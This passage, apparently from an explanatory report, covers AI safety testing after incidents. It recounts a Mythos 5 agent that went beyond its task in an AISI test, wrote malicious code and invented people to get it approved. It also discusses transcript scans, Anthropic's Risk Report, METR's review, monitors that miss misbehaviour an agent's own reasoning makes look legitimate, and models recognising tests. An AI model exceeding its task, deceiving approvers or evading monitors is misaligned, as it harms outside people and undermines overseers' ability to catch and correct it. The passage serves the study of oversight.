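AISI has also added monitoring that can flag or block an out-of-scope action as it happens. Like the backup controller that catches a robot's pendulum before it falls, blocking an action prevents anyone from seeing what would have happened next. If a monitor had blocked the malicious code in July, AISI might not have learned that the agent would invent people to get it approved.

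According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic analysed its own incidents and found that one of its monitors, which reviews records afterwards, would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in one incident. The model's mistaken reasoning made its actions look legitimate. A monitor that relies on an agent's account of its actions can share the agent's error, so it also needs to check where those actions are directed.

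AISI now assumes when designing tests that a capable model may exceed its task, and limits in advance how far it could go. It also checks that every task can be solved by the intended route. This check removes a cause of the July incident, but also removes the conditions in which agents seem most likely to exceed their task. People outside the laboratory will sometimes give agents impossible tasks by accident, so somebody should keep testing how agents respond to such tasks in a sealed replica.

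These losses seem worth accepting. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The test is supposed to examine whether an agent behaves well, so the safety of outsiders shouldn't depend on its good behaviour. OpenAI is making a similar change. CyberScoop reports that the company will review how outside organisations test its models, including their requests for internet access.

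### How little a clean record proves

After July, AISI also scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

Such a scan can give false reassurance. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company found its three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and in August these turned out to contain a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

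This is much better evidence than the first scan, but the result still depends on the filter detecting internet access and on Claude recognising misconduct by other Claude models. A search can also find only what the models have already had the opportunity to do.

The same problem affects broader claims about safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, meaning a tendency to act against their developers' intentions. It bases this partly on experience with earlier Anthropic models and partly on tests of the current ones. The report acknowledges, as limitations, that behaviour might change suddenly as models grow and that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The July incident and the October replays make both possibilities hard to dismiss.

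METR reviewed this part of the report in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment had been low in July. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR says that Anthropic removed nothing and that the conclusions stayed the same.

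METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models had limited abilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. If so, a clean record with one model gives little assurance about a more capable successor, which may have the same tendencies and be more able to act on them.
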